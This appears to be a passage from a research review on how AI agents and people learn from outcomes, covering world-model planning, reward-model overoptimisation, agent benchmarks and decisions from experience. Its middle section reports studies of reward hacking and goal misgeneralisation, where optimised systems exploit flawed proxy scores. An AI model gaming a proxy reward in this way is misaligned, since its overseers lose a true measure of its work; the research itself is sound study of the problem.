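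The problem is common but not universal. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) found a one-sided error in the video game Pong, where a learned model never underestimated its policy's return in 48 runs. However, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all the planners it compared were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. It found no evidence that its own planner, which combines gradient-based optimisation with sampling, exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone did.

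More accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better choices. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) saved 128 candidate plans from each of many situations and ran them all in a simulator to find the best. Further training reduced the model's prediction error in all 18 set-ups, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the error fell by 23% but the choices did not improve. After the training, the model picked a different plan in 80% of situations, but the new plan was better in only 13% and worse in 16%.

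The explanation is that an error shared by all the candidate plans hardly affects their order. Training had mostly removed errors of this kind in the cube task. Lu and colleagues therefore measured only the error that could reorder the plans, and a fall in this error predicted better choices more reliably than a fall in total error did. They also had the planner use three separately trained versions of a model and penalise plans on which the versions disagreed. This partly cancels errors the versions don't share, and it did better than a single version in 12 of the 18 set-ups.

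Real outcomes can correct a model if the agent tries the actions that the model overvalues. For a self-driving car, this experience consists largely of crashes, as Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER*. They instead had weaker drivers fail in a simulator, while an expert labelled each situation with the right action and its value. Their planner learned from these failures before it drove, then used its own driving to update its predictions of movement, reward and collision risk. Every type of collision was rarer when the planner updated all three predictions than when it updated only those of movement.

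### Actions that the agent hardly ever tries

An agent cannot learn from the success of an action it never takes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system has to succeed with a rare action before it learns to use it. They built a puzzle in which they could calculate the ideal choice exactly.

A locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and beside it lie a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In one game in 20 the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failure looks the same in both cases. After k failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives

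P(lock has changed) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

| Failures of the key | Ideal belief that the lock has changed | Chance that the key works next time | Chance that the hammer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

An agent with one try left should therefore use the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two. The hammer has the higher expected utility once the belief passes 44%.

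Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million such games, in which a scripted player switched tools with a probability equal to the ideal belief. The models learned to switch with almost exactly the same probability. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, that group doesn't change the model.

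This training moved choices towards the optimum in both directions, rather than strengthening the habit of using the key, which wins most games. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. For locks that change in 30% of games, where one failure is reason enough to switch, the probability after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best policy. The models' probabilities no longer matched the ideal beliefs, because the reward depends only on the choice.

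The results were very different when the original games rarely included the right switch, from the key to the hammer after two failures. The researchers made it rare by mixing in a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. When players chose the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they chose it in 1 of 232 or fewer, all 90 runs failed. Training even reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer, by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the hammer hardly ever did.

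These models rarely tried the hammer only because they had seen few examples of anyone using it. They did not calculate that another trial wasn't worth the cost, which is why Rothschild's seller stopped experimenting.

The puzzle had nine rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and tools. In most runs, the model learned to switch for all of them or for none. It learned none of the rules in 138 of the 210 runs, all nine in 53, and some in 19. In one run, the model's probability of switching for one of the rules rose by 93 percentage points, even though it never tried the alternative tool for that rule during training. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

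The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The researchers could calculate this number from the original model before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning was 10% when the expected number was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was 80.

The grouping of attempts matters more than their number. A run of 102,400 attempts can cover 25,600 problems in groups of 4, or 400 problems in groups of 256. Only about one problem in 20 has a changed lock, so the 400 problems include about 20 in which the hammer can succeed, fewer than the 35 needed for even odds. The agent learned to switch in only 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4. When each of the 400 problems was shown eight times, it learned to switch in all 10 runs, because each repetition is a new group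 with a new chance of success.

The 90 runs therefore failed because they had too little training. With four or eight times as much training on a switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the number predicted from the count was 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, a 50% chance of learning it would take about 40 times the original training. Continuing one run also works better than starting again. When all the training went into one run, 9 of 10 models learned to switch, but when the same amount was split between eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 learned to in any of the eight.

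In 910 further runs with different learning rates, model sizes and versions of the algorithm, this count always predicted learning better than the number of problems or attempts did. The threshold of 35 is less general, since a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. All the models were small, with at most 85 million parameters, and the experiments covered one kind of puzzle and one family of algorithms.

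### Training on the wrong reward

In these puzzles the reward was correct. When designers can't write down what they want, they often train a reward model to predict human judgements and use its score as a proxy reward. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised against such a score. A large reward model played the part of the human judges and supplied the "true" score, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed the curve

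gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to the kinds of output that strong optimisation produces. Many of them were rare in the reward model's training data, so the model scores them on superficial features that used to go along with quality.

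*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found curves of the same form in simulated robots. The planner starts from a policy copied from demonstrations, tries variations on it, and favours those that a learned scorer rates highly. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The copied policy opened it in all 10 runs and averaged a true return of 898. With a perfect scorer, hard search raised the return to 1,090. With a scorer trained on one author's comparisons of 300 pairs of clips, the same search did not open the drawer in any of 20 runs, and the return fell to 216.

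This scorer had passed the usual check by matching 97% of the human comparisons held out for testing. The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs that the author could not tell apart, because the planner has to choose between plans that are just as similar. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they left out the 55 close pairs.

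The effect of searching harder for a high score from the same scorer varied by task. The true return rose and then fell in two walking tasks, fell from the start in the drawer task and one other, and rose throughout in a task with a window. More labels of the same kind also had mixed effects. Going from 500 to 2,000 computer-generated labels made hard search safe in the drawer task, but in a task where the arm slides a plate, the return was still far below that of the copied policy. New labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from episodes that the planner had produced with an earlier scorer, its return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

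An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. More training on the original levels would not have corrected the error, because running to the end always earned the same reward as collecting the coin. The agent improved when the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, so that running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

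A wrong reward can also come from a simulator. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a language model to buy products that met a list of requirements on a simulated shopping site. A second language model generated the pages and judged whether each purchase was a success. The researchers then replayed the agent's actions on a working version of the site. After 30 rounds of training, the simulator passed 37 of 1,024 attempts that really failed, and after 75 rounds it passed 131. The number of real successes that it marked as failures stayed between 8 and 12.

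Training on this faulty signal still helped. The agent's true success rate rose unevenly from 29.5% after 30 rounds to 56.5% after 150, but an agent trained on the working site reached 63.5%. Correct rewards helped even when the agent still saw simulated pages. From the same starting point, 30 more rounds led to 51% with the simulator's rewards and 60% with the true ones. In another comparison, correcting only the false successes in half of the groups gave 60.5%, compared with 45% with no correction. Correcting both kinds of error gave only 55%, but with 200 test tasks and single runs, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

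Shared errors again did little damage in the same kind of group training. Mao and colleagues found 434 groups with at least one wrong label, and in 422 of them the error changed what the agent would learn. In the other 12, all the labels were wrong in the same direction, so the attempts still tied and the group had no effect on learning.

### What the experimenter supplies

In nearly all of these experiments, someone with access to the truth corrected the errors. Tian and colleagues traced the faulty positions by comparing them with the simulator, and Mao and colleagues had a working shop to check against. Sun and van der Schaar point out that most language tasks have no such check, so designers have to estimate the reward from human data.

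Bakshi and Bose tested a person's judgement in place of the true reward. Their planner adjusts how hard it searches according to how well its scorer ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. When the true return decided which proposal in each pair was better, the planner hardly searched at all with the human-trained scorer, and it opened the drawer in all 50 runs. One author's labels had trained the scorer, so that author's comparisons could not reveal any mistakes the two shared. With those comparisons, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's comparisons, it opened the drawer in all 10.

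The experiments also depend on being able to start again. Tian and colleagues ran each new plan from the same starting point, and the key-and-hammer models made 102,400 attempts without breaking anything permanently. If the puzzle had contained a trap, the first mistake could have ended the run. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent outside a simulator would survive long enough, or see enough successes, to learn the same thing.

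## Experiments with language-model agents

The systems in the last section learned by changing their own parameters. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before deploying it, so an agent built on one has to learn through text. The agent keeps notes, or the software around it saves records of past runs, and the model reads these before its next decision. An outcome changes the agent's later behaviour only if the text includes a lesson from it and the model acts on that lesson.

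Language-model agents only approximate expected-utility maximisers. They don't store a list of probabilities and utilities, and the writing experiment in the first section found no sign that the preferences they express motivate them. To find out why such an agent chose badly, researchers have to estimate what it believed and valued.

### Beliefs, values and choices

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared each move a language model made in a simple grid world with the best move available given its estimated beliefs and values. The model, a small open one called gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it saw the full map at every step. The researchers estimated its beliefs by training classifiers to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activations. They estimated its values by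 working out which squares it would have to prefer for its moves to make sense.

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to being in a position where moving up is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, and a 20% probability to being in one where the two values are swapped. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2. If the model moves left, it loses 0.6 in expected value according to its own beliefs, and this loss is the belief–action gap. It loses another 0.2 to uncertainty, because a model that knew its position could always get 1.

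Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers made the model move at once and 0.268 when they let it reason first. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so reasoning doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap by giving the model a more precise idea of where it was. In three cases the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The usual errors in goals, models, estimates and risks don't explain a move like that, because the agent had the information it needed and didn't use it.

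The experiment's main weakness is its estimate of the model's values, which predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among four directions would get 25% right. Part of the fall in the gap may therefore come from a better estimate of the values rather than better choices. The model also had no memory of earlier steps, so the experiment doesn't test learning.

### A buying desk with delayed costs

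*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, a test of learning that closely resembles the shop agent's problem with empty shelves. A model runs the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells about 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with regular accounts. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, in which it can search the business's records and read its own notes. It then orders stock and decides which accounts to protect against shortages. When stock runs short for a protected account, the business automatically buys the missing goods on the local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

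Some of the losses from buying too little are hidden. The sales records leave out shoppers who found an empty shelf. If a product sells 9 kg on a day when its shelf is empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably nearer 18 kg. In 12 of the 18 tasks, accounts that receive short deliveries also order less in later weeks, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce an account's orders by two-thirds. In the other six tasks, the accounts don't react. The same six businesses appear in both kinds of task, and on the first morning each business looks the same in both.

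Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models for a total of 859 quarters and compared them with a fixed rule that orders stock according to the last 14 days' sales, corrected for empty shelves.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program that follows wholesalers' usual practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
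| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of the 16 models | −$8,667 |

Only the three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average, and none of them beat it in every run. The nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined more closely all bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule did, and runs with smaller purchases also had lower earnings.

The models often failed to act on their own forecasts and notes. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra wrote that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, but again ordered too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days. After weeks with many empty shelves, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in 50 cases that they should stock more, but raised their orders in only 8 of them. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the larger orders,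 the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

The results were similar for the accounts. In 69 of the 323 quarters where accounts could react (21.4%), models wrote that falling orders were connected with their own short deliveries. They also protected all six accounts within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%). The second figure may understate the models' performance, because some protected their accounts early and had little left to do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had covered 93.5% of its accounts' products by day 14. A fairer measure is how much more each model extended protection after day 14 when accounts reacted than when they didn't. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points, and no model's difference was clearly above zero.

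Grok 4.7 ran one business in both versions and wrote each time that it had no evidence that shortages reduce later orders, so it would leave protection off until it saw some. This did no harm in the version where accounts didn't react. In the other version, orders from unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their normal level, and Grok's notes on the last day still listed the effect as unconfirmed. A run by Gemini 4 Argon did much better by protecting some accounts before others. It protected two on day 2. By day 10 their orders had held steady while the other four accounts' orders had roughly halved, and it protected those four the same morning. An agent can find out that its model is wrong by varying its actions and comparing the results, and Argon did both.

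SMB Bench mainly tests incomplete models. Unlike the shop agent, a language model can think of the right explanation without anyone having listed it, and one did in about a fifth of the quarters. But the right hypothesis rarely led to the right purchase, so much of the loss looks more like a belief–action gap than the result of an incomplete model.

Training on outcomes reduced this gap. Bansal and colleagues restored saved mornings from earlier runs and had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, play each one four times to the end of the quarter. Chance events were the same each time, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions. They rewarded the attempts that beat the original run. On a business it had never seen, the trained model cancelled protection 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and it lost more than $10,000 in 1 of 12 quarters instead of 3. It recognised hidden demand about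 as often as before (86% instead of 85%), but it stuck to its decisions more consistently. It still lost $4,495 per quarter on average, and its improvement of $1,489 over the untrained model could be due to chance. In an earlier attempt, they had rewarded the model for individual onion orders. Its score on those orders rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell.

Bansal and colleagues kept only the delayed effects that did measurable damage in most of the simulated businesses, so the tasks are not a typical sample of what happens in a shop. A human buyer who saw an account's orders fall could phone the customer and ask why, whereas the models had only records. Each run lasts one quarter, so the results don't show whether a model would improve over several years in the same job.

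### Lessons from bad luck

Researchers can separate good decisions from lucky ones by replaying a morning with the same chance events. An agent at work sees only one result, and it may mistake a coincidence for a rule if it writes a lesson from that result. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how often this leads to a worse choice.

The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. In one example, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. A model read an account of an agent that chose the better tool because of its record and then hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from this run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory method. A new session of the same model then received the full record of both tools, the result of the last run and the lesson,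 and picked a tool for the next run.

One failure should hardly matter here, because it lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, and the other tool's rate is 60.4%. Yet across 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson. It did so 0.4% of the time when it read an irrelevant note instead, although it still saw that the last run had failed. At these success rates, the lesson would cause between two and three extra failures in every 100 runs that follow a chance failure.

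In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson increased switching in these tasks by about 4 percentage points, and every switch it caused was a mistake. In the other half, which lacked this statement, the increase was about 18 points. Switching is less clearly wrong there, because a sensible reader might suspect a lasting fault. But the lesson gave the model no new facts about the tools, and models shown the same failure without the lesson almost never switched.

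Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after a chance failure. One of Opus's lessons described a single failure as "expected variance". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 5 and 3 points. The table shows the six models with larger effects and two attempted remedies. The first remedy added an instruction for the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand. The second gave the writer the same instructions after successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change.

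| How often the model picked the worse tool | Ordinary lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson that judges the decision | Same instructions for every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
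| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both remedies helped on average, but neither worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 hardly responded to either. Nakayashiki suggests, without having tested it, that the ordinary instructions cause part of the problem. After a failure, they require the writer to explain the cause and how to prevent it in future, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Lucky successes did much less harm. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, models that read the resulting lesson picked that tool again 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those that read an irrelevant note.

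The agent's value estimate is imprecise because it gives one result too much weight, as people often do when they judge decisions by their outcomes. The test was easy in one respect, because the model could check the lesson against hundreds of recorded runs, which many working agents don't have. None of the failures came from a broken tool, so the experiment can't rule out that teaching an agent to ignore bad luck would also teach it to ignore a real fault.

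### Games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 new text games that involve no luck but whose rules the agent has to discover. The rules often contradict common sense. In one game, the way to get promoted is to steal a colleague's lunch rather than work hard. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can carry what it learns from one attempt to the next. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible score where the researchers could calculate it and an estimate otherwise. The learning gain is the average score over the last two or three attempts minus the average over the first two or three.

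All 11 models improved when they played through OpenCode, a program that lets a model keep files and run calculations. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for GPT-5 Mini to 25.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and gained 23.0 points. The researchers also tested three of the models with simpler software and varied what those models carried forward.

| What the agent carries forward | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
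|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Full records of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Reflections on each attempt | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| General lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| Instructions revised after each attempt | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Procedures taken from successful attempts only | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

Full records gave the largest gain on average, although not for every model. An agent can also go back to them when a conclusion turns out to be wrong, whereas a summary keeps the conclusion and may lose the evidence for it. In a game about making gems, one agent based on Opus 5 had tried a single fusion of advanced gems, jade with opal, which produced only slag. Its revised instructions then ruled out all fusions of second- or third-tier gems, including many it hadn't tried and one that would have worked. Li and colleagues present this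 as an illustration and don't claim that it explains the difference between the methods. Full records don't always prevent such mistakes. Another Opus 5 agent, playing through OpenCode, decided after a failed fusion that it should never combine third-tier gems, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. Both agents gave up after very little evidence, although a failed trial does little harm in this game and the next attempt starts afresh.

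Some agents remembered what had worked but not why. In half of the games, the characters or objects change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by only 2.2 when the characters or objects did. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the menu kept changing and the king had rejected some of those dishes.

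Whether people did better than the agents depends on which people are compared. Between 21 and 30 people played each game. The peak of the best player in each game averaged 84.3, higher than the best agent's 81.8. But the average peak of all the players was 43.6, lower than that of every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini. The figure of 84.3 is also biased upward by the optimizer's curse, because it uses the highest of more than 20 results for each game, whereas an agent's figure is the average of three trials.

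The top three players in each game varied their actions more than agents based on Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, the players set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases, compared with 52 of 238 for the agents. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers picked these players for their high peak scores. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* by following the same players over repeated games. In a small version of Othello, for instance, beginners tend to make the move that flips the most discs, which often weakens their position later. With practice, people shifted fairly steadily towards moves that pay off in the long run, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often didn't last.

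Learn2Play Bench isolates incomplete models and insufficient exploration. It leaves out most of the conditions that make these problems dangerous elsewhere, because the same action always has the same result, every attempt ends with a correct score, and an agent that ruins one game can start another.

### Repeated gambles

Language models have done very well in some simpler tests. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. In the first, players draw cards 80 times from four decks. Two of the decks pay more at first but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and four came close to the upper-confidence-bound rule.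 In another task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Four of the five models beat people, but most of the models' mistakes came from continuing to use the old rule.

These results show that a model can learn the values of a few simple options well when it sees every past choice and result. They provide little evidence about rare losses, because an agent can learn from a penalty only if it occurs within the 80 draws.

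In the remaining task, whether a player's bets are near-optimal depends on the goal. Players see how many of ten boxes are red and how many are blue, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their score. To maximise the expected score, a player should always choose the more common colour and bet 95%. Two of the models bet around 90% whatever the odds, while people bet about 25% when the odds were close to even and more when the odds were better. A player who bets 95% on the more common colour for eight rounds, each with six boxes of one colour and four of the other, multiplies their score by about four on average but has only about an 11% chance of finishing ahead. For an owner who would rather not lose nearly everything, the models' utility function ranks the bets wrongly, even though their beliefs about the odds are good enough to pick the right colour.

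More recent tests measure how well agents collect evidence separately from how well they use it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave players four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time while the others did so 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons between 2 and 15 times and then named the odd one out. Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games, and both people and the best models succeeded in about 61%. When the models reasoned at length, several drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

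Models also tend to stay with their first choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options paid out equally often, and people divided their choices about evenly between them. The models nearly always started with the first option and, at their most predictable settings, switched after a loss only 3% to 9% of the time. This loses no reward when the options are equal, but it can if one of them might later improve. A model's stated intention to explore is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they expressed the intention had no correlation with how rare or novel their choices were.

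### Predictions written down in advance

An agent can learn more from a result if it first commits to a prediction. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* with a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites the software around a fixed language model. The agent tries each version on a small set of tasks, and the procedure keeps a version with a top score. This selection is prone to the optimizer's curse, and the chosen versions scored lower on new tasks than on the tasks used to choose them.

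In one condition, the agent kept a document of its beliefs about which changes help and why. Before testing each change, it predicted which tasks would improve, and afterwards it corrected any beliefs that had led to a wrong prediction. For example, it predicted that answering from a summary would help with long tasks, but the change fixed five tasks and broke four others. The agent then limited the summary to cases where the model had given no usable answer, which fixed five more tasks and broke none.

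On all five benchmarks, this agent's software solved between 2 and 15 percentage points more of the new tasks than the software of an agent without the document. Both agents could read every earlier score and transcript, so the advantage came from keeping and correcting explicit beliefs. For the two memory benchmarks, Chen and colleagues reported the best of three versions on the new tasks, which inflates both agents' scores. They also found that a separate model predicted the effects of changes better when given the real document than when given a copy with falsified conclusions.

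The agent's lessons didn't always carry over to a new situation. For a benchmark of everyday apps, it had designed software that made the language model reread all its notes at every step. When the researchers switched to a wordier language model, the notes outgrew the model's memory limit and 99 of 372 tasks ended without an answer. At the highest reasoning setting, the software then solved 52% of the tasks, while software designed by the agent that had kept no document solved 69%.

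## Experiments with people

People are the best-studied agents that learn from outcomes. An experimenter can tell one group the odds, let another discover them by trial and error, and compare the two groups' choices.

People also depart from expected utility in ways that an artificial agent need not. They tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight, they forget much of what they see, and they like to think well of themselves. A finding is therefore more likely to apply to other agents if it depends on which evidence people saw rather than on how they reacted to it.

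### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt, complete and representative of the situations where the learner will apply the lesson. A tennis player, for instance, sees within a second where each ball lands. In a wicked environment, feedback is late, incomplete or unrepresentative, so experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

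Hogarth gives the example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid in patients before they had symptoms. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. His diagnoses came true because he caused the disease, much as the overconfident manager's forecasts came true because of how the manager delegated.

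In the first experiments below, participants get prompt, accurate feedback, but on too few cases. In the later ones, the feedback also doesn't show how much of a result was due to luck or to someone else.

### Rare events

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one result drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked at no cost, and then chose one gamble to play for money. For each choice in the table, 25 students read the odds and 25 sampled.

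| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
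| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare result were less likely than the other group's choices implied. The last row is most like the shop agent's problem with contaminated deliveries. The gamble there is slightly worse on average, and twice as many students accepted it in the group that sampled. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance.

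The first two rows also show how people depart from maximising expected utility. Both chances of winning in the second row are a quarter of those in the first, so an agent that maximises expected utility would make the same choice in both. Yet among the students who read the odds, 36% chose the 4 in the first row and 64% chose it in the second.

The students who sampled typically clicked only 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the last row, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss at a lower rate than its true probability, and all 12 accepted the gamble. Of the other 13, 6 accepted.

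Small samples are right on average, but more people err in one direction than in the other. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see the loss too rarely, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it too often. The average is still right because the people who see the loss too often are further off. Across the six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare result less often than its true frequency.

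This bias makes people too bold, because an option with a rare loss usually has good early results. In the hot-stove effect, an agent abandons an option after early bad results, which makes it too cautious.

### How much of the gap is sampling error

Hertwig and colleagues called for a separate theory of choices based on experience. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that prospect theory was enough. In that theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people overweight small probabilities. Fox and Hadar applied it to the original data, using the frequencies that each student had seen instead of the true odds, and most choices then fitted its predictions.

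The fourth row of the table illustrates their point. If 100 people draw eight times from each gamble, about 82 of them will never see the 32. Most of these people will be choosing between a gamble that has never paid anything and one that sometimes pays 3. Because they don't know the prize of 32 exists, they can hardly be said to underweight it.

Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of the frequencies the students had seen, so neither poor memory nor poor arithmetic could explain much of the gap.

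*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one of the options was certain, and much smaller when both were risky. The typical person drew 20 samples in total, and in 36% of cases people never saw at least one of the possible results.

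Wulff and colleagues agree that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap, but do not think it is the only one. They picked out choices in which people had seen a result at close to its true frequency, such as 9% to 11% of the time when the true figure was 10%. Six problems had enough of these choices to analyse, and the gap remained in five. Earlier experiments had tried to reduce or remove sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times, and still found gaps of 3.5 to 26.1 points. These methods also change other things, since people who must draw 100 times cannot decide for themselves when they have seen enough.

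People may also give recent draws too much weight, which would make them neglect a rare result that came up early. In the original experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. But of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 10 found this effect, 9 found none and 2 found the opposite.

Sampling error would affect even an artificial agent that had perfect memory and weighted probabilities without distortion. People whose samples missed a possible result followed their evidence more closely than those who had seen every result, choosing the option with the higher average in their own sample 89% of the time, compared with 66%. Small samples also made the choice look easier than it was, because they exaggerated the difference between the two options. The averages people saw typically differed by about 40% of the larger one,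 while the true averages in the described gambles typically differed by 19%.

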